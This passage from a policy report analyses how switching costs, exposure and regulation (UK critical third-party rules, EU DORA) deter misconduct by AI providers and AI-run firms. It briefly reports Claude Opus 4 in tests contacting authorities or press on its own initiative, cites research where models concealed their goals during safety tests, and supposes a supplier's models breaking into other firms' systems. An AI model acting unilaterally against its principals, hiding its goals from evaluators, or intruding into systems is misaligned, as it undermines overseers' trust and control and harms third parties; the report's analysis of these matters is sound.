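Only the easily replaced provider stands to lose enough to be deterred. Higher profits could deter the provider built into its clients' operations, but its V would have to be about 2,930. No amount of future profit would deter a provider without a substitute, because its clients would stay whatever it did.

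The values of s are invented, and nobody seems to have measured s for a real AI provider. It would depend on facts that clients and regulators could find out:

- How long does a client need to move its work to another model and test the result?
- Do rival providers have enough spare computing power to take new clients?
- Has the client kept any staff who can do the work themselves?
- Can it end the contract early and take its data and instructions with it?
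- Do the rivals have the same fault, perhaps because they use the same underlying model?

The answers can change without anyone intending it. A bank that gives its customer complaints to an AI provider may keep its experienced staff for the first year in case something goes wrong. If the service works well, the bank will be tempted to let them go, which would lower s. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed after its outage, which shows how strongly software can tie clients to a supplier even when competitors are available.

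The US government, a very large client, broke with Anthropic in February 2026. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. That suggests Anthropic was closer to the first row of the table than the last, although signing agreements is quicker than moving the work. Few clients have the Pentagon's money or its power to attract suppliers.

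### What changes when AI runs the firm

The table would look the same if people ran all three providers. Replacing those people with AI systems could change each part of the inequality, sometimes in the firm's favour and sometimes against it.

An AI-run firm would have few employees to resign or report misconduct. Resignations would matter less because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a firm that can hire AI workers doesn't depend on people's willingness to work there. Misconduct would also be exposed less often, though this is an inference from ordinary companies, where employees bring many frauds to light. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as a result, even the easily replaced provider's expected loss would drop from 81 to 27, and misconduct that gained it 50 would be profitable.

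But AI workers might also report their employers. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional company. Software can also keep a complete record of its actions, which investigators could read. A firm that wanted to hide wrongdoing would presumably choose a model less likely to report it and keep fewer records, so whether the wrongdoing is exposed may depend on whether the law requires such records.

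The threat of dismissal or prison can restrain human executives but may not work on an AI manager. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal sanctions would add little deterrence for a system that already expects its developer to switch it off. They think such systems must have property and contract rights before the law can regulate them directly. This suggests that a fine would deter an AI manager only if the manager had something of its own to lose or goals that the fine would set back.

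A human chief executive can collect a bonus for this year's profit and leave before the scandal, while an AI manager with no bonus might give full weight to the firm's future profit. But if its developer replaces it with a new version every few months, the AI could have a shorter horizon than any executive. The law would also still reach some people, because Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being. Shareholders would still lose money when the firm did.

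After a scandal, an AI-run firm could announce that it had replaced the faulty model. Salib and Goldstein note that developers already have a strong incentive to replace such models, because a system that shares more of its owner's goals is worth more. We can only guess how clients would respond. If they believe the replacement fixed the problem, they have less self-interested reason to leave, and s falls.

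Clients would sometimes be right to believe that replacing the model had fixed the problem. They could test the old and new models in the situation that led to the offence and compare what they did, which is impossible with executives. However, Salib and Goldstein cite research in which models concealed their goals during safety tests, so a good result might not be conclusive. The new model would also work for the same owners, and if they had rewarded the old model for profit alone, the new one might learn the same habits. Similarly, PG&E's new board faced much the same incentives as the old one.

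Clients' own AI agents could make switching easier. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more decisions about which suppliers a business uses. An agent could plausibly rewrite a client's instructions for a rival model and test them overnight, when a team of people would need months. That would raise s. Agents could also watch for changes in quality or price that busy people overlook, as many Google users seem to overlook Bing.

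But an agent follows the preferences its owner gives it. Some depositors moved their money because their bank financed a pipeline or a gun manufacturer, though they gained nothing by moving. An agent told only to find the cheapest reliable supplier wouldn't switch for such reasons. The supplier might also have built the agent, in which case the client would be relying on the supplier's own agent to recommend a competitor. Easy switching would therefore help most against misconduct that harms clients, and could make little difference to third parties.

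The state may be less inclined to rescue a firm with hardly any employees. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that governments bail out firms for their political importance. The American carmakers bailed out in 2008 and 2009 employed many voters, and Lockheed, bailed out in 1971, was vital to the armed forces. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, AI is unpopular, and other companies could reuse its chips and data centres. An AI-run provider would have an even weaker case for a rescue based on jobs. But if hospitals and banks could not operate without it, the government would have to keep the service going, even if it let the shareholders lose everything.

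### Rules for suppliers that banks can't do without

Financial regulators already supervise some technology companies because so many banks depend on them. In the European Union, about 29 per cent of the 3,383 major technology incidents that financial firms reported in 2025 began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

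Britain calls such suppliers *critical third parties*, although in this report's terms they are counterparties of the banks. The Treasury can designate a supplier, usually on the regulators' recommendation, if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. Regulators can then demand information from the supplier, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

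In July 2026, the UK Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, as the first critical third parties. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Some of the cloud companies also sell AI models, but supervision covers only the services on which the financial system depends, so it would cover a model only if regulators counted it as part of such a service. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate particular AI firms as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

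The EU's equivalent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025, and authorities had designated 19 suppliers under it by July 2026. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct supervision too. *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the same expectation, which is still a forecast by officials and not a designation.

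DORA already affects AI developers through their contracts with financial firms, which must obtain certain terms from technology suppliers, including rights to audit them, end the contract and get their data back. In a July 2026 statement, European regulators told financial firms what to expect when using the most advanced AI models, but placed no new legal duties on the developers (Mondaq, *Frontier AI And DORA*).

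Both regimes focus mainly on keeping services running. If a supplier's models broke into other companies' systems, these rules might give regulators little reason to penalise it unless the break-ins also threatened its service to banks. Designation isn't a mark of good conduct. The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, told Parliament that it implies no judgement about a supplier's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

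Designation could have the unwelcome effect of lowering a supplier's borrowing costs, because investors might take it as official confirmation that the state would not let the supplier fail. This is only an inference from large banks, and the British designations are too recent to show whether it is happening.

### Making it possible to leave

The contract terms that DORA requires are one way to raise s. If better exit arrangements raised s from 0.05 to 0.15 for the provider built into its clients' operations, that provider's expected loss would rise from 21 to 51. Misconduct worth 50 would then be unprofitable, even with the same fine.

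Besides getting its data back, a client leaving an AI provider needs the instructions it wrote for the model, the records of what its agents did, and tests to show whether another model does the work as well. It can keep these itself from the beginning. If the client paid the provider to train a custom version of a model on its data, it may be unable to move that version and would then have to train another one elsewhere.

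A fallback supplier shortens the wait. Form3, one of the companies that Britain designated in November, runs its payment services on several clouds at once so that payments can continue if one cloud fails. A bank could send a small part of its work to a second AI model every day and regularly practise sending all of it. This costs more than using one supplier, and the two models may need different instructions to produce the same result. But a bank that has practised switching can credibly threaten to leave, which may be enough to win better treatment.

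Fallbacks can fail if everyone needs them at once. Suppose a provider has 100 clients of equal size, and its two rivals each have enough spare computing power for 15 of them. Only 30 clients could leave at first, however good their exit plans were, just as few airlines could have moved quickly from Boeing to Airbus. A regulator would miss this problem if it checked each client's plan separately. It would need to add up the demand all the plans would place on each rival.

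Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, because the developer can't withdraw a client's copy or make it worse. They would also have helped with another kind of interruption in June 2026, when the US government reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Clients still need hardware and people who can run the model, and open models carry safety risks because their safeguards can be removed.

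An open model can limit how badly a commercial provider treats a client, even if the model is not as good and the client never uses it. Suppose the client gets value worth 100 a year from the best commercial model and would get 80 from an open one at the same cost. If switching costs almost nothing, the client will leave once the provider's misconduct costs it more than 20 a year.

Each client pays for its own fallback, but all clients benefit if the provider behaves better because many of them could leave, so they will tend to spend too little on preparing to leave. Regulators therefore have a reason to make rehearsals of leaving compulsory for important services. DORA already requires suppliers that support critical functions to take part in simulated cyberattacks, and a simulated departure would test whether their clients could manage without them.
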